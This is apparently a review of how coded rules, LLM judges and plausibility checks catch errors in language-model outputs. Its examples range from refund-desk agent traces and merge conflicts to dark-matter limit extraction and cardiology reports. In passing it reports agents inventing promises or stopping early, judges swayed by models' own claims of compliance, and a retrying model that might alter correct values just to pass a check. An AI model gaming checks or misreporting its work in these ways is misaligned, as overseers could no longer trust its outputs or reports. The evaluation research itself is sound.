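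### Eight rules and an agent that skips steps

Faults in a process can be harder to see than faults in a table because they may not affect the final answer. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests. A script produces runs that follow the procedure exactly, and a second program plants one fault in each copied run. There are six kinds of fault, with 50 examples of each, plus 100 correct runs.

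Mohammadi compared eight coded rules with Qwen2.5 14B, a small language model. The rules check, for example, that the agent confirmed eligibility before paying a refund and that it paid the authorised amount. The model was tested in two roles. In one, it read only the request and the final reply. In the other, it read every step and checked each against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Eight rules | Judge of the reply | Judge of every step |
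|---|---|---|---|
| Order looked up twice, refund policy never read | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Policy requested for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refund without an eligibility check | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Agent stops too early | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| Correct runs flagged | 0% | 33% | 0% |

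The rules missed two of the six kinds of fault entirely. No rule required the agent to read the policy, and none checked the wording of the reply. The overall detection rate was 67% because the rules caught the other four kinds. With a different mix of faults, it could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

The judge detected none of the faults with rates of 34% to 76% in the middle column. The first four kinds leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text as for the correct run and gave the same verdict. Its detection rate on these faults is therefore its false alarm rate on the runs they came from. For this reason, Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates on matched pairs. This difference, the d − a in the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, is zero here. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an apparent detection rate of 99% because it flagged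 397 of the 400 runs.

The 18% in the last row depends on four invented sentences that Mohammadi planted. The judge of every step caught the promise of a €10 voucher all eight times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts combined. The detection rate would have been 100% with the voucher sentence alone and 2% without it.

A ninth rule, requiring the agent to make the same calls in the same order as the script, could close one of the gaps. It caught all 50 cases where the agent had not read the policy, with no false alarms on the 100 correct runs, which raises the rules' overall detection rate to 83%. Mohammadi then tried it on 60 runs by a real agent, and it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original checks had passed. In 25 of those 27, the agent had referred the case to a human more than once, and in 17 it had referred the case without checking eligibility. The written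 procedure requires that check before any money moves but doesn't explicitly require it before a referral.

Some of the 27 may contain real faults, since the original checks can't detect an unread policy or an invented promise. But repeating a referral is at worst clumsy. The rule had no false alarms on the scripted runs because it described the script. Correct controls are useful only if they vary as much as real correct outputs do.

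The judge also missed real faults more often than planted ones. The original checks found 13 faulty runs by the real agent, all of which had stopped too early. The judge that assessed every step caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in a rerun at about the same time. The planted early stops all ended with a promise to look into the matter, while the seven real ones that the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded like a solution.

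### Invalid code that a judge accepted

In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash combine conflicting edits to the same part of a program. Shen planted no errors, but coded checks could prove some of the results wrong by testing whether the finished file had leftover conflict markers, failed to parse as Java or declared anything twice. Five of the 132 results failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, had accepted four of them.

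Shen concludes that the judge accepted code that doesn't parse. That is true of at least two of the four cases, because three of the five failures were parsing errors and the other two were duplicate declarations.

The judge had a different task from the checker. It was given the disputed lines, the model's version and the version the developers had chosen, and had to decide whether the two versions meant the same. It wasn't given the whole file, so it could hardly have detected a declaration repeated elsewhere. It was strict about meaning. In an earlier test on 292 results with human labels, it accepted none of the 111 bad ones and rejected 64 of the 181 good ones. The five failures therefore show that a judge's approval of the meaning can't replace a parser, which checks syntax with very little computation. They don't show that the judging model is poor at spotting broken code. Passing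 the parser isn't enough either, because code that parses may not compile, let alone do what the developers wanted.

### When the checker and the judge disagree

Outside such experiments, nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so a developer may only be able to compare the checker's verdicts with the judge's. Kruthof (2026) made this comparison for research proposals in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models wrote proposals for 38 briefs, in some cases while a user kept asking for more novelty or another component. The briefs contain 234 hard constraints, such as a maximum budget or a minimum sample size. Code could check 104 of these (44%) because they include a number to look for in the text. The rest require interpreting the study design.

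On 2,981 constraint checks where the code found a relevant value, it agreed with an LLM judge 96.3% of the time. The checker flagged 0.5% of the cases and the judge 3.9%. These published rates correspond to roughly the following counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 11 | 4 |
| Checker accepts | 105 | 2,861 |

Nearly all the agreement is about constraints that neither side flagged. A program that accepted everything would agree with the judge 96.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p with the agreement q that two assessors would reach by chance if each flagged cases at its own rate but independently of the other:

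κ = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

Here q is 0.005 × 0.039 for both flagging plus 0.995 × 0.961 for both accepting, or about 0.956. Kappa is then (0.963 − 0.956) ÷ (1 − 0.956), or 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa can be lower where agreement is higher. The two sides agreed 89.6% of the time on budgets, with a kappa of 0.61, and 97.9% of the time on numeric ranges, with a kappa of zero.

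The checker only compares numbers, so it can miss a violation that a proposal describes without giving the relevant total. The judge could also mark a constraint as "stretched", for example when a proposal handles it ambiguously, but the checker has no such category. If only outright violations count, agreement rises to 99.4% and kappa to 0.37, so the extra category explains part of the disagreement but not all of it.

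The judge's verdicts aren't a safe standard either. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the same proposals for adherence on a scale from 0 to 4, their scores differed by about half a point on average. Human raters were stricter than the judge that marked individual constraints. Of the 486 constraints both assessed, the humans flagged 61 and the judge 26. In 21 cases the humans found a clear violation where the judge marked the constraint as satisfied. One possible reason is that the judge also read the models' closing statements that they had met the constraints. Kruthof had removed these statements from the humans' copies.

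The checker's kappa with the human raters was also 0.16, on 172 cases, so their verdicts don't support the checker's. Pairs of human raters averaged a kappa of only 0.46 with each other on the constraints that code could check, so their labels are an uncertain guide to which verdict was right in a particular case.

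## Studies of how constraints are written, mined and learned

Code applies a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong. A rule can be too strict, which causes false alarms, or too loose, which lowers the detection rate. How often each happens depends partly on where the rule came from.

### Rules that people declare

The database design by Lee and colleagues, *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, lets the author of a query attach rules to anything a language model produces in it. One example is a query where the model predicts a prescription dose and a rule requires the dose to lie within a range of possible values. The author also sets how often the model may retry after a violation, and whether a record that keeps failing should continue, be left out or stop the whole query. The design has six classes of rule:

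| Class | Example | Who decides | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The dose lies within a range | Code | The dose is in the range |
| Inclusion or exclusion | A summary leaves out test results | Code for exact words, a model for meaning | The listed words are absent; nothing certain about meaning |
| Grounding | A laboratory result comes from the patient's record | Code for copied text, a model for summaries | The copied text is somewhere in the record; nothing certain about summaries |
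| Soundness | The reasons for suspecting sepsis are valid | A model | Nothing certain |
| Relevance | An extracted history is medical | A model | Nothing certain |
| Assertion | Every link in a report works | Whatever test the author writes | Depends on the test |

Lee and colleagues call rules checked by code completely reliable. That is true for detecting violations of the rule, but not for detecting wrong doses. If the range is 250 to 1,000 mg and the patient needs 250 mg, a dose of 1,000 mg still passes. A range written only with adults in mind may reject the correct dose for a small child. The paper's rule for dates of birth accepts months 01 to 12 and days 01 to 31, so it rejects month 19 but accepts 31 February.

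Rules can also conflict. A query might require a patient's conditions in full detail and forbid identifying information, but diagnosis dates and hospital names can identify a patient. The paper proposes a design without experiments, so it offers no evidence on how well people write such rules. It acknowledges that declaring a rule is easier than knowing which rules a query needs, because the rule writer has to anticipate how the model will fail.

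### SPADE: rules from prompt edits

Developers often record a model's failures unintentionally when they edit its prompt, for example by adding a word limit when its answers are too long. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) used these edits as a source of rules.

SPADE compares successive versions of a prompt. In one example, a prompt for film recommendations first asks for a concise note, then limits it to 100 words, and later forbids any mention of the user's race. GPT-4 turns each edit into criteria and writes Python functions to test them. Some functions count words, and others send a yes-or-no question to a language model. SPADE generated 416 candidate functions from nine prompts and their edit histories.

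Many candidate constraints are duplicates, and some are wrong. In a public trial of the tool, for example, GPT-4 had to test whether answers avoided unrelated ideas, and it wrote functions that searched for phrases such as "unrelated", which off-topic answers rarely contain.

To choose among the candidates, SPADE needs outputs that someone has labelled good or bad, about 75 for each prompt. It runs every function on all of them and looks for the smallest set S that meets two conditions:

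minimise the number of functions in S, subject to

detection rate of S ≥ α

false alarm rate of S ≤ τ

The set flags an output if any of its functions flags it. The researchers set α to 60% and τ to 25%. The problem is NP-hard, but a standard solver took about a second at most because there were so few functions and outputs.

The second condition has to apply to the whole set of functions. For a prompt that suggests outfits, 67 functions each met the 25% limit, but together they flagged 88% of the good outputs. Even 67 independent rules that each flag only 3% of good outputs would together flag 1 − 0.97⁶⁷, or 87%, of them.

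The smallest set can also leave out useful functions. If all the labelled outputs happen to be short, a good length rule catches nothing and SPADE drops it. A second version therefore adds a penalty for every dropped function that no selected function makes redundant. For example, a function that only requires a list is redundant if another requires a list of at least two items, since any output that fails the first also fails the second. GPT-4 identifies which functions make others redundant, and on average 82% of the pairs it identified were correct.

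The rates in the table are averages over the nine prompts, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Functions kept | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every candidate | 416 | 100% | 100% |
| Keep those under 25% individually | 235 | 99.7% | 32% |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| Smallest set with the penalty | 168 | 93% | 10% |

The SPADE paper's summary reports 14% fewer functions and 21% fewer false failures than simpler baselines, but both figures are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the false failure rate fell by two thirds, from 32% to 10%, and the number of functions fell by 29%. SPADE chose the functions using the same outputs that produced these rates, so the rates probably overstate how well it works.

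Its successor, EvalGen, gives people a larger part in choosing the checks. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had users mark outputs as good or bad while GPT-4 wrote candidate checks, then used the marks to select checks. Nine practitioners tried it, and their criteria changed as they read more outputs. Some went back and changed earlier marks. The researchers call this criteria drift, and it means that both the marks and the checks selected with them can go out of date.

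*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,087 prompts with 12,623 criteria for checking the answers. Two small models trained on this collection scored 0.82 at proposing criteria for unfamiliar prompts, against 0.68 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had written the reference criteria, in three rounds of drafting and revision, and the score measures only how similar two criteria are in meaning, using a model that converts text into numbers. "At most five highlights" and "at least five highlights" would presumably score as very similar. The result shows that small models can imitate a longer GPT-4o process, but not that the criteria catch errors.

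### AutoPyVerifier: rules from labelled outputs

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) keeps rewriting its functions, whereas SPADE selects from a fixed pool. It starts with a batch of outputs labelled correct or incorrect and looks for a small set of Python checks that correct outputs pass and incorrect ones fail.

1. A language model reads labelled examples and writes up to three initial sets of checks.
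2. The program runs each set on all the labelled outputs and gives it a score.
3. The model, acting as a critic, studies up to ten wrong outputs that the best-scoring set accepted and ten correct ones that it rejected. It lists loopholes, excessive restrictions and redundant checks.
4. The model then writes up to three revised sets, which join the pool.
5. After 20 rounds, the program returns the set with the highest F1, or the smaller one if two are level.

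The score in step 2 is:

score = F1 + w₁ × √(ln(1 + T) ÷ (1 + t)) − w₂ × number of checks + w₃ × balance

T is the number of revisions so far and t is how many of them started from this set, so the second term favours sets that have rarely been revised. Balance is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the correct outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. This discourages sets that accept or reject everything.

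Five models each built checks for answers by GPT-4.1 on four benchmarks. The final sets had only one to six checks. The largest gain, 55.0 points of F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, came on ComplexFuncBench, where a model has to call functions that search for flights, hotels and taxis. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the same checks to answers by a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Model that wrote the checks | GPT-4.1's answers, initial → final | Flash-Lite's answers, initial → final |
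|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.7 → 62.4 | 49.7 → 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 47.9 → 84.9 | 49.7 → 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 49.7 → 49.7 |

The 55-point gain disappeared on the second model's answers. Six of the ten scores for those answers are exactly 49.7, which suggests that these sets of checks returned the same verdict for nearly every answer. Transfer was better on IFBench, a test of following instructions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks scored 81.5 on the first model's answers and 79.5 on the second's.

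The scores for GPT-4.1 come from the same labelled answers that guided the search, so they measure how well the checks fit those answers, not how well they would do on new ones. The second model's answers are a fairer test, but the questions are the same.

Format tests were the most common checks at the start of the search and were even more common among those that survived. Tests for the mere presence of some content declined, while tests of internal consistency and rough tests of logic increased. Many of the surviving checks are plausibility constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro's set for ComplexFuncBench rejects a run if the final reply contains "unable to find", even though that reply is sometimes correct. The set also requires a taxi search whenever the request contains the letters "cab", so a question about a flight's cabin class could trigger a false alarm.

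Some of the checks are less independent than they look, because a language model first extracts the fields that the Python code tests, such as the final answer. If it extracts the wrong value, the code tests the wrong value. The best set for competition mathematics also requires a field called "reference_answer". The check isn't reference-free if this field holds the true answer, and if the language model fills it in, the verdict depends on the model's own solution to the problem.

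GPT-4.1 scored higher on all four benchmarks when it could run the checks on its drafts. The largest gain was on IFBench, where its score rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. On the mathematics problems its score rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, which is only four more of the 60. These were again the questions used to build the checks.

Labels are needed only to build the checks, which can then run on unlabelled outputs. A team should keep some labelled outputs out of the search for checks, so it can test whether the checks work on new outputs. The team also needs these held-out outputs to estimate the rates of missed errors and false alarms, which it uses to correct for both.

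### Rules inferred by language models

A model can also propose rules directly from data. In *Model Input Verification of Large Scale Simulations*, Neykova and Groen (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the input files for Flee, a program that simulates how people flee conflicts. They also gave it an explanation of Flee and of the software for writing rules. They report that Claude correctly inferred 22 of the 23 rules an expert had written by hand.

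The paper's own comparison is less favourable. The 22 include two lists of allowed values that were too short. For border and route closures, Claude allowed only "country" and "camp", although three other types are valid. It had seen only sample files and treated values missing from them as errors. A third rule was too loose because it let conflict zones have a population of zero, although an empty zone produces no refugees. Excluding these three, Claude matched or improved on 19 of the 23. One improvement corrected the expert's rule, which had allowed latitudes of up to 180 degrees when the maximum is 90.

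In a second test, Neykova and Groen described 13 rules in words and judged 11 of Claude's implementations correct. One of their published examples looks wrong. The rule requires the population shares in each column of a file to add up to 1, but Claude's code adds up each row. It would reject every row of a file with one column of shares for three age groups, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The researchers' code adds up the columns but requires a total of exactly 1, so rounding errors can make it reject a correct file. Claude's code accepts totals from 0.99 to 1.01. Generating the rules took less than an hour, and checking them took several hours.

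Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026), in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, describe a newer system that builds rules from errors that went undetected. They gave three open models faulty records from five datasets and had the models write rules to catch the same errors in future. Four filters then test whether a rule runs, whether it catches the record that prompted it, how many similar errors it catches, and whether it adds anything to the other rules. According to the paper's text, at least 87% of rules ran when the prompt described each function's parameters, but the detailed results include rates as low as 58%.

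The rules' average F1 on the records that prompted them was 0.66. They did best on values with extra text, such as a postal code followed by a district (0.87), and worst on contradictions between fields (0.40). Contradictions are hard to catch in Austrian addresses, for example, because the postal code 4232 covers nine municipalities and Vienna has 23 codes. A rule that pairs each code with one city would reject many correct addresses. Telling the model which field was wrong, and how, raised F1 by 0.33 on average, so finding the error accounts for much of the difficulty.

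The final sets had between 2 and 136 rules. When Glock and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the sets caught at least half of the faulty records in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, which holds tax data, accepting six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. Relaxing the limit similarly for flight data raised the share by only 9 points and flagged 6.7% more of the correct records. The researchers appear to have chosen the rules using the same test data they scored them on, so the rules could raise more false alarms on new data.

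### Testing a rule before use

Some faults in a rule can be found before it runs on any output. *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (2026) describes a step that checks whether a rule's fields exist, their types fit and its thresholds are plausible for the dataset. The threshold check works only if the dataset has few gross errors.

A rule should be tested both on known good outputs, to check that it isn't too strict, and on outputs with seeded faults, to check that it isn't too loose. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a rule that is always true gets a perfect score on good outputs, so it also alters each correct result in up to five ways and counts how many altered versions the rule rejects. *AssertLLM2* (2026) likewise tests rules about computer chips on a correct design first and then on designs with planted bugs.

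*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) shows that rules written by models are often too loose even when they raise no false alarms. Zhang and Zhai asked five models to write rules that the result of a software function must satisfy, for 420 functions from real projects. A set of rules counted as correct if the original code never broke it during the project's own tests. It counted as complete if it was correct and also caught every fault planted in the function, about 24 on average. This is a strict standard, since a single missed fault means failure. GPT-5, the best model on this measure, produced complete sets for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the models, fewer than half of the correct sets were complete.

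Another way to find a loose rule is to search for a wrong output that it accepts. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) does this for tasks where each input has only one correct output, so any second output that satisfies the rule proves that the rule is too loose. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that wrongly allowed results below −1. The program obeyed the rule, so a proof checker found no error, and only separate tests revealed the mistake.

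The hospital can test its osmolality rule in the same way. With a tolerance of 1, the rule catches a glucose of 54 but misses one of 4.5, because that puts the result off by only 0.7. Reducing the tolerance to 0.5 catches both, and the correct record still passes.

A second correct record may show that the new tolerance is too strict. Suppose another patient has the same glucose and urea but a sodium of 140.4, which the laboratory prints as 140. If the laboratory calculates osmolality from the unrounded sodium, it gets 291.0 and prints 291. The rule gives 290.2 from the printed values, so it rejects a correct record over a difference of 0.8. The hospital would have to ask the laboratory how it rounds, or accept that this rule can't catch the 4.5.

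The good examples therefore need to be varied, and there need to be enough of them. If a rule has a false alarm rate a, the chance that it flags none of n independent correct outputs is (1 − a)ⁿ. For a false alarm rate of 1%, that chance falls below 5% only when n reaches 299.

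## What checks catch in running data pipelines

A team can test its rules on correct outputs and planted errors, but it can't choose which errors real documents will produce. Systems in use show which errors occur, though most lack the reference answers needed to calculate a detection rate.

### A repository of dark matter limits

A dark matter experiment that finds nothing still sets an upper limit on the particle's coupling, the strength of its interaction with ordinary matter, for each possible mass. Papers usually present these limits as a curve on a plot, not a table of numbers. The AxionLimits repository tracks more than 600 of them, and a single volunteer does most of the curve tracing and conversion to common quantities.

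*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that uses language models for this job. It searches new preprints, extracts the curves and proposes additions, which a human expert must approve. One version is a fixed pipeline that reads each limit from up to five sources: data files supplied with the paper, tables, the text, coordinates stored in the plot's vector graphics, and an image of the plot. Code then applies several checks, which Yuan and Ramanathan call guards, and picks the best remaining reading.

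| Guard | What it tests | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the text | The traced curve is typically within a factor of 100 of the values stated in the text | Code rejects the curve |
| Mass range | The masses are not far outside the range in the abstract | Code may reject the reading |
| Conversion registry | A reviewed list covers the quantity on the plot's axis | A human reviews the paper |
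| Magnitude | The values are plausible for that quantity | Code may skip the conversion |

The comparison with the text catches only large errors, and only if the text states at least two values within the curve's mass range. For the QUALIPHIDE experiment, the text stated only one value, 1.5 × 10⁻¹², so the comparison didn't run. The pipeline's curve had 1.35 × 10⁻¹² at the same mass. This 10% gap was a real error. The experimenters had raised parts of their limit to follow a statistical convention, and the pipeline had traced the line without that adjustment. Even if the text had stated more values, the error would have been too small to exceed a threshold of 100.

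Other rules only affect how the code ranks readings. For example, it ranks curves lower if they are nearly flat or cover a short range of masses, since these are often bad traces. Some real limits are flat or narrow, so this plausibility constraint can demote a correct reading.

### A conversion applied twice or not at all

Many of the largest errors came from conversion. One paper plots the square of a coupling, g², while the repository stores g, so someone has to take a square root. In an early version of the pipeline, both the language model and the code could do this. Suppose the limit on g is 10⁻⁸, so the plotted value is 10⁻¹⁶:

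| Square roots taken | Stored value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻⁸ | None |
| None, because each step leaves it to the other | 10⁻¹⁶ | Eight orders of magnitude too small |
| Two, because both steps convert | 10⁻⁴ | Four orders of magnitude too large |

Yuan and Ramanathan put the error at about eight orders of magnitude for both a missing square root and an extra one. Both figures can't be right for the same curve, because an extra root always causes half as large an error, in orders of magnitude, as a missing one. Either mistake would ruin the record, and a unit check would catch neither, because g and g² are both dimensionless here.

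The pipeline now has the model copy the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity on the axis. Only code converts the values, using one reviewed registry of formulas. After this change, the curve from the same paper was within 0.04 orders of magnitude (about 10%) of the reference.

The registry also needs a strict rule for recognising quantities. An earlier version looked for familiar symbols, so it accepted g_s g_p, a product that contains g_p, and applied the wrong conversion without alerting anyone. The pipeline now compares the whole description with the registry and sends unknown quantities to a human.

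A model can still take the square root itself and label the result as squared. The magnitude check can catch this because the couplings g are tiny and their squares are far smaller. If a curve is labeled "squared" but its values are in the normal range for g, the code doesn't take another root. In one case this kept a curve within 0.06 orders of magnitude of the reference instead of six orders away. The check acted on three papers, one of which was still wrong by 3.4 orders of magnitude because of a different error.

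This guard changes how the code treats the data, so a false alarm would create the kind of error the guard is meant to prevent. Another automatic repair, which restores missing powers of ten when values fall outside the allowed range, carries the same risk. A correct g² curve can look like a g curve with a missing power of ten, so the pipeline turns the repair off whenever it cannot determine which quantity the plot shows.

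The benchmark can't confirm all of the registry's formulas. The scoring program uses the same registry to convert the reference curves, so if a factor of two is missing from both conversions, the curves still match. Yuan and Ramanathan therefore checked the factors against the repository's code and the physics literature.

### How often the guards acted

Yuan and Ramanathan ran the pipeline with Claude Fable 5 on 329 published papers whose limits were already in the repository. The guards rejected or demoted at least one reading in 50 papers (15%). The comparison with the text rejected 26 traced curves, and the unit and convention checks sent 20 papers to human review.

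As Yuan and Ramanathan note, these counts don't show how often the guards rejected a valid extraction or lowered its priority. Whether the comparison helped or did harm depends on how many of the 26 curves it rejected were wrong. Scoring the rejected readings against the repository's own curves could settle this, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

Many errors still got past the guards. An extraction counts as a success if its mass range overlaps the reference's by more than 90% and at least 90% of the compared values are within a factor of two. Only 20.9% of the 249 eligible curves met this standard. Many of the failed curves presumably covered too little of the mass range or had errors too small for the guards, which were designed to catch errors of a hundredfold or more. But for two papers on one type of coupling, the typical error was seven orders of magnitude.

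The other version of the system is an agent, a language model that chooses how to read each paper and writes its own code instead of following the pipeline's fixed rules. It succeeded on 52.6% of 272 eligible curves. On the 248 papers where both versions could be scored, the agent succeeded on 54.8% and the pipeline on 21.0%.

This comparison shows that a system can do well without these particular guards, but not that they made the pipeline worse, because the two versions differ in almost everything else. For a search that covered a very narrow range of masses, for example, the pipeline took a few approximate values from the text, while the agent extracted the detailed curve from the figure. The agent also has checks of its own, since it can compare its curve with limits quoted in the paper and start again if they disagree. Measuring the guards' effect would require running the pipeline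 with and without them, or adding them to the agent.

The agent also made choices that no range or unit check would catch. From a paper with both an optimised and a conservative limit, it chose the optimised one, but the repository has the conservative one. Human reviewers see each proposed curve in red on a plot of all the existing limits, which helps them spot implausible values, but they still have to read the paper to know which limit belongs there. The pipeline has processed new preprints since the summer of 2026, and the repository hasn't yet merged any of its proposals.

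### Heart measurements from Portuguese reports

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography Reports?* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026) gives scores detailed enough to work out the effect of one check. Open models read 1,342 reports from a Lisbon hospital on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They had to extract two indices that use blood pressure to measure how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. Each report has ten fields, one for each index in each of five vessels or groups of vessels. Doctors measure only suspicious arteries, so 86.4% of the fields should be empty.

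The first check removed values outside the known range of the indices. Morgado and colleagues used it only with a prompt whose example reports contained implausible values, presumably so that the check would catch values copied from them, so their results don't isolate the check's effect. Compared with ordinary examples, the implausible examples and the check together changed precision (the share of extracted values that belong in a field with a measurement) and recall (the share of measurements found) by at most 0.005 for the three general-purpose models. This comparison is uncertain because three models have identical scores on all five measures for the ordinary examples, which suggests a copying error in the published table.

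The second check searched the report for each extracted number and discarded any it couldn't find. The next table shows its effect on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, when the prompt had no examples. The counts are calculated from the published rates and the 1,820 measurements in the reports, then rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Free generation | After the check | Schema enforced | After the check |
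|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right number in the right field | 1,510 | 1,500 | 1,260 | 1,250 |
| Wrong number in a field with a measurement | 100 | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| Number in a field that should be empty | 240 | 240 | 760 | 220 |

With free generation, the check discarded about ten correct values and almost no wrong ones. Morgado and colleagues found that it was removing values when the model had corrected a typing error in the report. If a doctor types "089" and the model returns 0.89, a literal search finds no match. The wrong values passed because they appeared somewhere in the report, perhaps as the measurement for another artery.

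When constrained decoding enforced the schema, the same check caught about two thirds of the wrong values, up from almost none, and discarded less than 1% of the correct ones. The reports and the model were the same in both cases, and the prompts were as similar as the researchers could make them. The detection rate rose because the model made different errors. With constrained decoding, it must have produced many numbers that weren't in the report.

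The published recall overstates the harm done by the check. Under the enforced schema, the check lowered recall from 0.803 to 0.739, but this measure counts a field as found even if its number is wrong. Nearly all the values lost from those fields were wrong. The check still didn't make up for the damage done by enforcing the schema, since free generation without any check produced about 250 more correct values and a similar number of wrong ones.

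A better check would search only the passage about the relevant artery and allow for common typing errors. Some typing errors would still need human review. In one report the doctor typed ",099", presumably meaning 0.99, and the model returned 0.099. This value passes a range check of 0 to 1, but the literal search discards it, probably rightly, although Morgado and colleagues list this case among the errors the model corrected.

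### Over-editing in official statistics

Statistical offices have used such rules for much longer, and their main complaint is the number of false alarms. According to Statistics Canada's 2009 quality guidelines, the share of soft-edit flags that point to true errors is often as low as 20 to 30%. In the Greek health survey described earlier, 11 of 416 flagged ages were typing mistakes, which is below 3%.

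Silva, Bucknall and colleagues, in *A Generic Tool To Assess Impact Of Changing Edit Rules*, measured the hit rate, the share of flagged values that were errors, for Britain's Annual Business Inquiry. They compared the data firms submitted with the same data after clerks had reviewed it, and counted every changed value as an error. For catering firms in 2005, 18 rules flagged 606 of 1,712 short questionnaires (35.4%). Clerks changed 32.2% of the flagged values.

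The 67.8% is a share of the flags, not of the correct values, so it isn't a false alarm rate as defined earlier. The published figures imply about 3,790 flagged values, of which 2,570 were unchanged. The rules covered 23 variables, or 39,376 values, and at least 1,220 of these were wrong. That leaves at most 38,156 correct values, so the false alarm rate was at least 2,570 ÷ 38,156, or 6.7%. Two out of three flags were false even at this seemingly tolerable rate, because most values were correct.

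A few rules caused most of the review work. In the 2004 catering data, two rules each flagged more than 37% of the questionnaires and two others flagged none. Silva and colleagues recommend relaxing the rule that fails most often and estimating the effect on the survey's totals before moving to the next. When they relaxed three rules for the 2005 data, 58 fewer questionnaires needed review. The relaxed rules missed 136 errors, but the estimated effect on any total was at most 0.65%.

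They also give an invented example of what a looser rule can miss. A firm reports a turnover of 120 and costs of 150, including 140 for staff. This breaks a rule that turnover must exceed costs, and a clerk who looks into it corrects the costs to 110 and the staff costs to 100. If the rule only required costs to be less than twice the turnover, the record would pass and both errors would remain. But the stricter rule would also flag every firm that really made a loss.

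Statistics Canada calls further checking over-editing when it has a negligible effect on the final estimates. Its guidelines draw on a 1997 paper by Leopold Granquist and John Kovar on how much editing is enough. One of their remedies is selective editing. *Quantifying Measurement Errors in Partially Edited Business Survey Data* explains that staff then review only those responses that fail a rule and could have a major effect on the results. Another remedy is macro-editing, which looks for suspicious totals first and traces them back to individual records. Granquist cites reported savings of 35 to 80% in manual checking.

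These methods protect totals, so the hospital can't adopt them as they are. A glucose value that is wrong by a factor of ten barely changes the average across 100,000 patients but could harm the patient it belongs to. The hospital could still rank its flags by possible harm, and it should record each rule's hit rate so that staff don't spend most of their time on false alarms.

Over-editing can also make data worse. Statistics Canada warns that clerks may change values just to make a record pass, and that at some point editing introduces as many errors as it corrects. This makes the British hit rate of 32.2% less reliable, because it counts every change as a correction. A language model that has to retry until its record passes could alter correct values in the same way.

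Stricter rules don't help catch small errors that firms repeat every year. If a firm always leaves out the same minor cost, its figures look normal and agree with last year's. Statistics Canada recommends comparing the figures with other sources instead.

Sometimes a value is suspicious because it has changed too little. The United Nations volume on data editing describes a test that the US Department of Agriculture applied to weekly slaughter figures. The number of pigs may stay the same from week to week, but their total weight should vary. If it doesn't, someone may have copied the previous week's figure. An ordinary range check, or a limit on how much a value may change, would accept the copy.

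### Plausibility checks on health records

Health researchers commonly sort their checks into three categories that Michael Kahn and colleagues published in 2016. Conformance checks test whether values follow the required format and definitions, completeness checks test whether the expected values are present, and plausibility checks test whether the values are believable. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors* uses these categories for records from a juvenile justice system. Usually no other source documents what such records contain, so the researchers could only compare them with other data in the same database.

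Conformance is close to schema validity and has the same weakness. For example, *Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance in nursing homes* checked whether dates had the format dd-mm-yy. If a supplier put the month first, 7 March 2020 would arrive as 03-07-20 and pass as 3 July. Completeness is hard to judge from the output alone. Most fields in the Lisbon reports should be empty, so a model that fills all ten is probably inventing values.

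*Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a 2024 review of 26 studies, found that 81% reported on completeness, 69% on conformance and 62% on plausibility. These figures measure how widely researchers use each category, not how many errors the checks catch or how many correct values they flag.

Researchers also differ in what they do with implausible values. The nursing-home project deleted them, whereas *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* kept 20 children whose body mass index broke a plausibility constraint (below 11 or above 35) in the main analysis and left them out only in a second one. The study did remove records that broke logical constraints, 5 for invalid codes and 19 for contradictions, such as a child who reported pain but whose pain site was "no pain".

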